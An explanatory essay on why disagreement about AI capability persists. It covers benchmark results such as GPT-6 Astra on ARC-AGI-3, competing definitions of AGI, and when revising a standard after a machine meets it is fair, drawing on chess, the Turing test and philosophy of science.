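# Why disagreement about AI capability persists, and how it could be tested

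## What exactly is in dispute when people disagree about AI capability?

People have argued about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do since the field began, and large gains in performance have not ended the argument. Today the argument is mostly about language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next words and then train further, often by rewarding correct answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Informed people often reach opposite conclusions about the same system, even from the same benchmark score.

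People disagreed about AI capability when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can work browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has several competing definitions but roughly means human-level ability across most cognitive work. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but denied that its test results proved AGI, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

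Brockman and Marcus disagreed less than the slogans suggest. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said only that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Marcus, who had no early access to the model, called his verdict very tentative. Neither questioned the published scores, but they disagreed about what the scores were evidence for, which depends on the kind of claim one wants to support.

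### Capability, reliability, usefulness and adoption

Capability is what an AI system can do at least some of the time, with suitable tools and instructions. Reliability is how often it succeeds on tasks of a given kind. Usefulness is how much a particular user benefits, after accounting for the effort of checking and the harm from errors. Adoption is how widely and how intensively people or firms use the system. People often conflate the four in everyday talk, though evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

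A model's capability, reliability and usefulness can differ widely, as Astra's launch shows. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, shows the model filling in an American tax form, which establishes a capability. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That score is evidence about reliability, and anyone giving the model such work should expect a good part of it to go wrong. Whether the model is useful depends on facts about the user that no benchmark measures. An office that spots mistakes quickly may gain a great deal from it, while one where a wrong figure can go unnoticed in a spreadsheet for months may end up worse off.

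Price also affects adoption. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, an article from early 2025, reported that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, cost about $30 per visual puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. The model had the capability, but few people would have paid for it. People can also adopt a model widely before anyone has shown that it benefits them. The same article cites survey evidence that growing numbers of American teenagers use ChatGPT for school assignments, which shows heavy use but not whether they learn anything. On its first day, Astra was available only to a limited set of organisations, so its near-zero adoption was no evidence of what it could do.

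Marcus granted the capability but asked about reliability. In the reply to Brockman, he called how robust the model's success would be outside the test "THE key question". Enthusiasts are wrong when they treat a striking demonstration as proof that a system will succeed routinely, and sceptics make the opposite mistake when they conclude from one failed attempt that the system cannot do the task.

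### What "AI can do X" leaves unsaid

Even a claim that is plainly about capability or reliability usually omits five things: which system and date the speaker means, which tasks, what help the system gets, what success rate the speaker requires, and whom the speaker is comparing it with. The results on ARC-AGI-3, one of the benchmarks in the Astra launch, are detailed enough to show what happens when each one changes.

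ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into an unfamiliar two-dimensional game with no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score reflects how efficiently it plays compared with a panel of human testers, as Januschewsky explains in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Suppose someone says that AI can master an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people can, and means that Astra, in September 2026 and with the set-up that suits it best, scores at least 90%. The claim is true, because Astra scored 99.9% according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

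The claim would have been false a few months earlier, since Januschewsky gives 7.8% for the preceding model. Someone who judged AI's ability at these games in the spring and never looked again would have been right at the time but badly wrong by the autumn.

Changing the help a model gets has nearly as large an effect. A model needs a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness. The reasoning effort the tester selects also matters, at least with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum setting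 also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

The same model can pass or fail depending on which tasks are used. If the test is the office-style work in OSWorld 2.0 instead of the games, Astra scores 72.6% and misses the 90% pass mark. It would pass if the mark were 50%. A speaker who demanded perfection would have rejected even the 99.9% on the games. That speaker would have had to wait until December, when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again only with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

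How good a result looks also depends on the comparison. Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness was a record among AI systems, but well short of 100% on a scale set by human players. ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That is a strong result against a typical player, but it is no evidence of how Astra compares with the best one, since about half of any panel does at least as well as its median.

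### Facts, standards and words

Once the speaker has filled in the five blanks, any remaining disagreement may be about a fact, a standard or the meaning of a word, and each kind needs to be handled differently.

The dispute over Astra's two scores is partly about facts and partly about which standard to apply. Constantin (2026) gives one reading in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. How much the harness contributed is a factual question, and there is evidence on it. In July, OpenAI turned on the same two kinds of help for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The harness plainly helped, but tripling a score of 7.8% gives less than 25%, so the harness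 cannot account for most of the distance to 99.9%.

People can know every score and still disagree about which one should count, because that is a question of standards. Using the same harness for every model makes rival models comparable and keeps their makers from tuning the test to suit them. The argument for testing a model with its memory switched on is that people also remember what they did a minute ago, and customers will use the model that way. The sensible choice depends on whether the goal is to rank models or to predict what a product will do.

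Other disputes are about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree on every movement and differ only over what "go round" means. Chalmers proposes detecting such cases by a "method of elimination". The parties stop using the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. The dispute was verbal if they find no such sentence. If they do find one, the dispute had substance, and they can argue about that sentence instead.

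Chalmers allows an exception because some words may express concepts so basic that the issue can't be stated without them, as might happen with "good" in a language that had no other moral term. A verbal question can also matter in practice when a law or contract depends on the word. For example, an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made "AGI" a contractual trigger. Brockman told reporters that this was no longer the case and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

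"AI can reason" is a good candidate for the test. Those who affirm it can point to ARC Prize's observation that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offers another hypothesis about language models in general: they model which word forms tend to follow which, repeatedly output likely next words, and the people testing them interpret the result as reasoning. Now bar "reason", "think" and "understand". Several questions survive:

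- How often will the system solve many-step problems unlike those in its training?
- Does it still succeed when someone rewords the problem or changes an irrelevant detail?
- What happens inside the network between question and answer, and does any of it work as a model of the situation described?

These are factual questions, so the dispute is at least partly substantive, and at present they have different answers. The mathematics of 2026 shows that the systems can solve hard new problems whose solutions a computer can check, because a valid proof is valid however the system found it. Bender's description of the mechanism may be accurate without limiting what the mechanism can achieve. Anyone who infers such a limit is making a prediction, and in mathematics that prediction has failed. Robustness under small changes varies by task. How the systems work internally is the least settled of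 the three questions. Bender argues that without a theory of how a system beats chance, scores on a finite benchmark do not establish a general capability, and Marcus also complained that he knew little about how Astra works. The model's shorthand is suggestive, but what a model writes down need not match what it computes.

Two people might agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. Chalmers's remedy is to split the term. "Reason₁" could mean solving new many-step problems correctly, and "reason₂" could mean doing so by a process like the human one. Many who say that AI reasons mean the first, many who deny it mean the second, and both can be right. This method may not resolve every dispute. Bender also holds that fluent text leads readers to imagine "a mind that isn't there". If the two sides also stop using "mind" and "experience", they may have no words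 left to state their disagreement. That could be a case of Chalmers's exception, and no benchmark score would be relevant to it.

### The main positions

People who disagree about AI capability are trying to explain the same record. By December 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that other AI systems had solved a second of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems and found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Agents write code and operate ordinary office programs. After early use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick found it close to the level of most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that were no longer just simple errors (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged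 AGI*, 2026). AI systems are weaker at judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

One camp expects superintelligence soon. The philosopher Dan Williams, who does not belong to it, breaks its view into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will sharply accelerate progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world in years, whereas electricity took decades. The argument is attractive because it does not require AI to be good at everything first. If AI can take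 over AI research, which relies heavily on the coding and mathematics it already does best, it can work on its remaining weaknesses itself.

Trends support the camp's view. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes skilled people. By this measure, Williams notes, the length of task that leading systems complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. There is also direct, though unclear, evidence of the feedback. Williams cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be read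 in several ways. Accepting the finding therefore depends partly on trusting METR.

Williams, who calls this position "responsible AI scepticism", accepts nearly all of that record but doubts the speed and scale of the change that the first camp expects. Self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and society may change more gradually. Williams does not dismiss the systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or suppose that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce. The case rests partly on a general presumption against predictions of the largest and fastest transformation in history. Williams concedes that no argument for this scepticism is decisive and that the first camp might be right, which matters a good deal for policymakers.

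The two camps disagree less about current systems than about what happens next. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and describe the debate over AGI's effects as a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change. That fits the argument about how fast societies absorb inventions, which takes up much of AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Written from the first camp, it disputes the claims of a rival essay, "AI as Normal Technology", that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold progress back. But part of the disagreement is more tractable than Fisher and Severini allow, because it rests on a factual question whose answer would move people in both camps. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, asks how much automated researchers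 could improve AI's algorithms if computing power and data stayed fixed. If the big advances need ever larger experiments, these researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

Bender rejects the question that the other two share. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies and never has. The term began in a funding proposal and now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and chatbots, which are separate systems built for separate purposes. Grouping them under one name makes each seem more credible. A chatbot seems more scientific because another program predicts protein shapes, and that program seems closer to a mind because the chatbot talks. The name also draws attention away from the people who produce the training data and those who answer for automated decisions. If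 this is right, "How capable is AI?" has no answer, and one should ask instead what a particular system does, for whom and on what evidence.

This advice is sound, and enthusiasts have as much reason to follow it as sceptics, but the description of the technology is now partly out of date. Bender insists that these are all separate, purpose-built systems. That is still true of a protein predictor and a face matcher, but no longer of the systems at the centre of the dispute. One model, Astra, plays unfamiliar games, writes software, solves research-level mathematics problems and fills in tax forms. Researchers can now measure the breadth of a single model, whatever they call it.

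## Have the goalposts moved, and when is moving them fair?

Enthusiasts often say this dispute persists because sceptics keep moving the goalposts. They mean that sceptics change their standard, the level of performance they require before saying that AI can do a task, after a machine has met it or when it is about to. Some sceptics have done this, but many others never accepted the old standard, and some who did had good reason to drop it. Companies have also lowered standards by declaring success under easier definitions.

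### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the best-known statement of it, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He credited the line to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, but Tesler writes in *CV*, a page about his career, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970.

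The famous wording is about what gets labeled AI. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text were central problems of AI until programs did them well, and then people came to see them as ordinary software. That can happen without anyone changing their view of intelligence. In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that other disciplines absorb whatever works, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. Tesler's own wording is about people's motive for denying that machines are intelligent. Many people, he writes, define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

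These are aphorisms and impressions, and other impressions suggest the opposite. McCorduck also recalled that people argued for decades over whether machines could think, "until the answer was, Of course". A better check is to find out who set particular standards, how they worded them, and what they did afterwards.

### Chess

Hofstadter is also the clearest example of someone changing a standard. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a prediction from the 1979 book that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people and liable to get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", or step back from a task, and that a program able to do that would not stay confined to chess.

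In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who came back to win the match. By then Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. In his book, he had classed chess with music and literature as creative work. He now counted only music and literature, because he believed they require a soul. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

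Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a Nobel laureate in economics, was among the experts in the same article who responded quite differently. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. He expected it to win through selectivity, a sense of which moves deserve attention, as strong human players do. He was wrong about the date and largely wrong about the method, since Deep Blue relied on brute-force calculation of enormous numbers of positions. Yet Simon said "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because it combined brute force with some selectivity, as people do, though in different proportions. He too revised his standard, but in the machine's favour, by accepting a method he had not foreseen.

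The philosopher John Searle called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, so the match did not contradict his earlier view. By contrast, the computer scientist Drew McDermott recalls in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that he had told students the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admits the mistake and criticises people "rushing to assure us that Deep Blue is not actually intelligent".

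Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, expected the goalposts to move again. After the 1996 match he asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game Go, or a computer that could fill in an American tax form without getting an audit. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players between 2015 and 2017, and OpenAI launched Astra with a demonstration of it filling in a tax form. Saffo had also required that the form avoid an audit, which makes reliability part of the test.

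### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*. He replaced it with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

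The technical prediction came true late. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each questioner held two five-minute text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, then judged which was the human. Questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they identified the machine correctly in only 27% of games, far below the maximum Turing had predicted. GPT-4.5 had been instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, it was chosen as the human in well under half its games.

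The prediction about language has not come true, because people still contradict anyone who says that machines think. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the result "barely made the news" and takes this as a sign that "we" raise the bar whenever a machine clears it. But the article does not name anyone who treated the test as decisive before 2025 and rejected it afterwards. The best-known objections were made long before GPT-4.5, so they could not have been excuses for dismissing its result. Searle published his in 1980. A year later the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass the test by looking up its answers, because it stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London,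 and Gary Marcus responded in *The New Yorker* that the test rewards evasion.

In the chess case a named person changed a standard, but in the Turing test case most of the apparent change came from a crowd whose members had disagreed all along. A crowd can seem to change its standard even when none of its members change theirs. Suppose ninety people doubt that machines are intelligent. Thirty would accept it if a program beat the chess champion, another thirty if one passed the Turing test, and the last thirty if one proved a major theorem. After Deep Blue, sixty doubters remain, and all say that chess doesn't count. After GPT-4.5, thirty remain, and they say that conversation doesn't count either. To anyone who interviews "the sceptics" each time, the standard will seem to have risen twice, though nobody has changed their mind about what would be enough.

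The same reasoning applies to enthusiasts. The first people to announce AGI will tend to be those who define it most loosely, even if none of them has loosened their definition.

### Easier definitions of AGI

Some people have loosened their definitions, though. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field and wanted to return to that broader goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when robots kept struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could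 do at a computer with an internet connection. Leaving out tasks like greasing a car moved the goalposts just as Hofstadter's demotion of chess did, but it made the goal easier to reach.

People now use definitions that measure different things:

- OpenAI's charter, from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Google DeepMind separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, and ranks systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman".
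- A psychometric proposal with thirty-three authors requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult.
- François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against these and similar definitions. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric, skill-acquisition and levels-based definitions did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may no longer hold. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3,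 for example, greatly strengthen the case for AGI under Chollet's approach. The broader finding does not depend on the date of the evidence. The same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another, so more test results won't settle the disagreement until the speakers choose a definition.

The people who declared AGI in September 2026 skipped that step. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, found no public evidence that Astra meets the charter's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Bauschard also notes that OpenAI did not officially declare AGI, and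 treats Brockman's phrase as a historical claim that might become obvious only in retrospect.

Someone can declare AGI early without having loosened the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that people now confuse generality with a high level of ability. He considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate, because one could ask them to do almost anything, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. By that older meaning, he argues, AGI arrived years ago. He made the same claim in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, so he didn't lower the bar to fit Astra. But his definition is much weaker than the one in OpenAI's charter, and readers can't tell from the headline "AGI is here" which one is meant.

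### A definition with money attached

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the meaning of AGI changed in the contract between the two companies. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and its charter was the only public guide to when AGI would begin. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This standard was much easier to check than the charter's, but it measured potential profit, so a narrow but very profitable product could meet it while a highly capable system that nobody paid for would fail.

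In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that "an independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended the agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft had reason to want a check. The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer settle the question itself, although Microsoft did not explain in the announcement how the experts would decide.

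The arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2026, new terms set the payments to run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era that September, the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term and said that OpenAI would instead aim to build an automated AI researcher and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. An earlier milestone was an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that AI developers use. Altman wrote "We may totally fail at this goal" in the post that set it, which Kellogg (2025) preserves in *Bluesky Thread*.

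On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result, and that nobody outside the company could check the work.

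The objection about checking is right, but OpenAI did not invent the whole definition after the fact. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the planned intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. However, Heaven called the intern "autonomous", whereas the September definition has a person directing it. The September definition also omits Altman's hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Most importantly, OpenAI had never said publicly how often the intern had to succeed or how much help it could have.

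The verdict depends on those omissions. OpenAI reports that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, which shows adoption. It also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Even an eight-hour task is well short of a few days' work. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI may well have met the goal if "can carry out" means that the system sometimes succeeds with a person steering. It had not met the goal if the phrase means that a researcher can hand over a job and expect it back finished. A human intern also needs steering, so the name doesn't settle which reading is right.

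### The accusation, step by step

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego have made the charge against sceptics in its most forceful recent form. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, complain of hypotheses that "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Spelled out, the charge runs as follows:

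1. Someone offered a standard as sufficient for a conclusion, such as "this machine is intelligent".
2. A machine met the standard.
3. The same person still refuses the conclusion.
4. The refusal is therefore unreasonable.

People rarely say that meeting a standard would be sufficient to show intelligence, so accusations of moving the goalposts rest on a false premise more often than the accusers suppose. Someone who says "AI can't even do arithmetic" is treating arithmetic as necessary for intelligence. When AI learns arithmetic, that person loses an objection but hasn't promised to concede anything. ARC Prize has been unusually clear about this. It warns that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not by itself prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of going back on its word now that Astra has scored 99.9%. Turing did treat success at his game as sufficient for practical purposes, though he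 allowed that a machine might think and still fail.

It can also be unclear whether a machine met the standard. Deep Blue plainly met the chess standard in 1997. GPT-4.5 met the numerical mark Turing set, but with the help of a persona. The research intern standard is vague enough that one side can announce success and the other deny it without either misreporting a number.

Hofstadter is a hard case because the premises behind the charge of moving the goalposts are true. In 1979 he said, in effect, that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion. He could then either accept that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or give up his claim. Davis, writing after the first match, noted that Deep Blue couldn't answer questions about what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one.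 It obviously lacked general intelligence, so the sensible option was to admit that the claim was false, which Hofstadter did publicly. The charge treats every refusal to call a program intelligent as evasion, when the person may have learned that a prediction was wrong.

### When a test stops measuring what it used to

A more general defence of revision comes from psychology. A test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants to know about, and it has construct validity to the degree that it measures that quality. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in 1955. They argued that to validate a test of something like intelligence, one has to show that its scores correlate with the other things that quality should produce. That evidence comes from a particular population, and the correlation may not hold in a different one.

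Psychologists put questions such as number series in IQ tests because people who are good at them tend to be good at many other things. A machine can be good at them without having those other abilities. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that took IQ tests. It recognised a handful of common question types and used a list of some 25,000 words. On some of the tests it scored above the human average of 100, though it could do nothing else. Mitchell similarly argues that a language model's score on the bar exam need not predict what the same score predicts for a person. How far benchmark results carry over to work is a separate and large empirical question.

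But people can use this defence against any result, because whenever a machine succeeds, a critic can reply that it succeeded in the wrong way. In 1996 Hofstadter said that one can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The next year McDermott used the same image to argue the opposite. He said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Both accepted that the method was unusual, but they disagreed about whether an unusual method disqualifies the result, which the comparison with flight can't settle.

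One answer to why the route should matter is that "intelligence" simply means a process like the human one. The dispute is then partly verbal, which Chalmers's method of barring the word would expose. The other answer, which can be checked, is that we can predict from the route what else the machine will be able to do. A program that wins at chess by searching positions should be useless at poetry, whereas one that wins by general insight should have some ability there too.

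### Revisions that predict and revisions that rescue

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good revisions of a theory from bad ones. Scientists rarely drop a theory because one observation contradicts it. They adjust an auxiliary assumption instead, and Lakatos thought this was often right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where to look for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, some astronomers supposed there was another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if it predicts new facts and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates what has already happened.

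On this test, the revision about chess did well. If beating a champion takes fast search and not general intelligence, Deep Blue's methods should not have spread to conversation, medicine or law, and they didn't. Later language models came from a different approach, learning from vast amounts of text. Hofstadter's fallback position did worse. If literature requires a soul, readers should not prefer machine-written prose to the work of good human writers, but Chen and colleagues cite a study in which they did. Hofstadter does not seem to have looked for another fallback. In a 2023 interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse human beings.

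Similar revisions to the Turing test had mixed results. A critic might say that GPT-4.5 passed by copying the surface features of human conversation, and predict that models of this kind will fail at long, original reasoning. That is a bold prediction, and results in mathematics in 2026 have refuted it. If the critic now replies that mathematics never required understanding either, that is a second revision, and the critic needs to make a new prediction. A more modest critic might have said that fluent conversation doesn't guarantee that a model can work unsupervised for several hours. OpenAI's own figures for research tasks still support that prediction, though they are changing fast and could stop supporting it within a year.

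Enthusiasts have to meet the same requirement. If AGI has arrived in the sense of OpenAI's charter, AI should outperform people at most economically valuable work, and economists can look for the effects. Someone who says "We are in the AGI era" without defining AGI has predicted nothing that could fail to happen. Gear Live suggested a good way to test the research intern. If AI is speeding up AI research, OpenAI should release better models faster than before, whereas higher spending on agents would not show a speedup.

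Lakatos set no time limit for judging a degenerating series, which can recover, sometimes after decades. He partly acknowledged this weakness. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a limit, the method never requires anyone to give up. Sceptics and enthusiasts can always say that the decisive failure or success is about to appear, so anyone using the method in a live dispute needs to set a date.

### Would people pass?

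A new standard may also be unfair because people would fail it. Research on animals has faced the same problem. Many had thought that only humans made tools. When Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees make them too, her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists must redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human.

In a 2013 paper on comparative psychology, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one form of this bias "anthropofabulation". Researchers define a mental ability by the human version and then exaggerate how well humans perform. For example, they deny that an animal shows "real" understanding if it relies on simple cues in a social task, although people often rely on simple cues in everyday life too. Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* applies the argument to artificial neural networks. Critics fault networks for biases, shortcuts and invented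 explanations, many of which psychologists have documented in people.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can work out, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that a difference in performance does not necessarily reflect a difference in competence, because people and machines may face different limits. For example, some images look like meaningless static to people, but an image-recognition network confidently labels them as objects such as a robin. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's label, the participants chose correctly more often than chance. Much of the apparent gap came from asking people and machines different questions. Firestone recommends giving both the same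 constraints where possible, and otherwise adapting the task so that neither fails for an irrelevant reason.

Several current standards look different when we check whether people could meet them. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, objects in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. People pass that test easily, and it identifies a real difference in how much text people and machines need. But Bach then describes a system that has "read far less than us" and reasons much better than us, which by definition no human can match. The coffee test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. It is a reasonable test of a household robot but a poor test of intelligence, because a paralysed physicist would fail it. McCorduck's remark that machines don't think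 like Einstein, "but then neither do most people", also applies to the demand that a system excel in every field before it counts as general.

The check can also count against an impressive result. In the study of GPT-4.5, each questioner chose between the model and a real person, so the people who played against it were judged human only 27% of the time. If winning this game measured human-like intelligence, those people would lack it. This is strong evidence that the five-minute version measures something else, perhaps how well a player matches the questioner's idea of a casual stranger online. Critics of the test can make this argument without a double standard, because it rests on how humans scored.

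Machines and people need to meet the same standard only when the claim is about intelligence or about matching people. A hospital may reasonably demand more of a machine than of a doctor if the machine's mistakes are harder to catch, and it doesn't need a theory of intelligence to justify this.

### What makes a revision fair

A fair revision needs a stated reason that implies something about the world beyond the result that prompted it. "Deep Blue wins by search, so it won't be able to discuss the game" is such a reason. "It isn't real thinking" becomes one only if the speaker adds what real thinking would allow a machine to do. The same standard applies to a company that drops a condition from its own goal. OpenAI, for example, could have explained why the intern no longer had to be autonomous and what it expected a supervised one to achieve.

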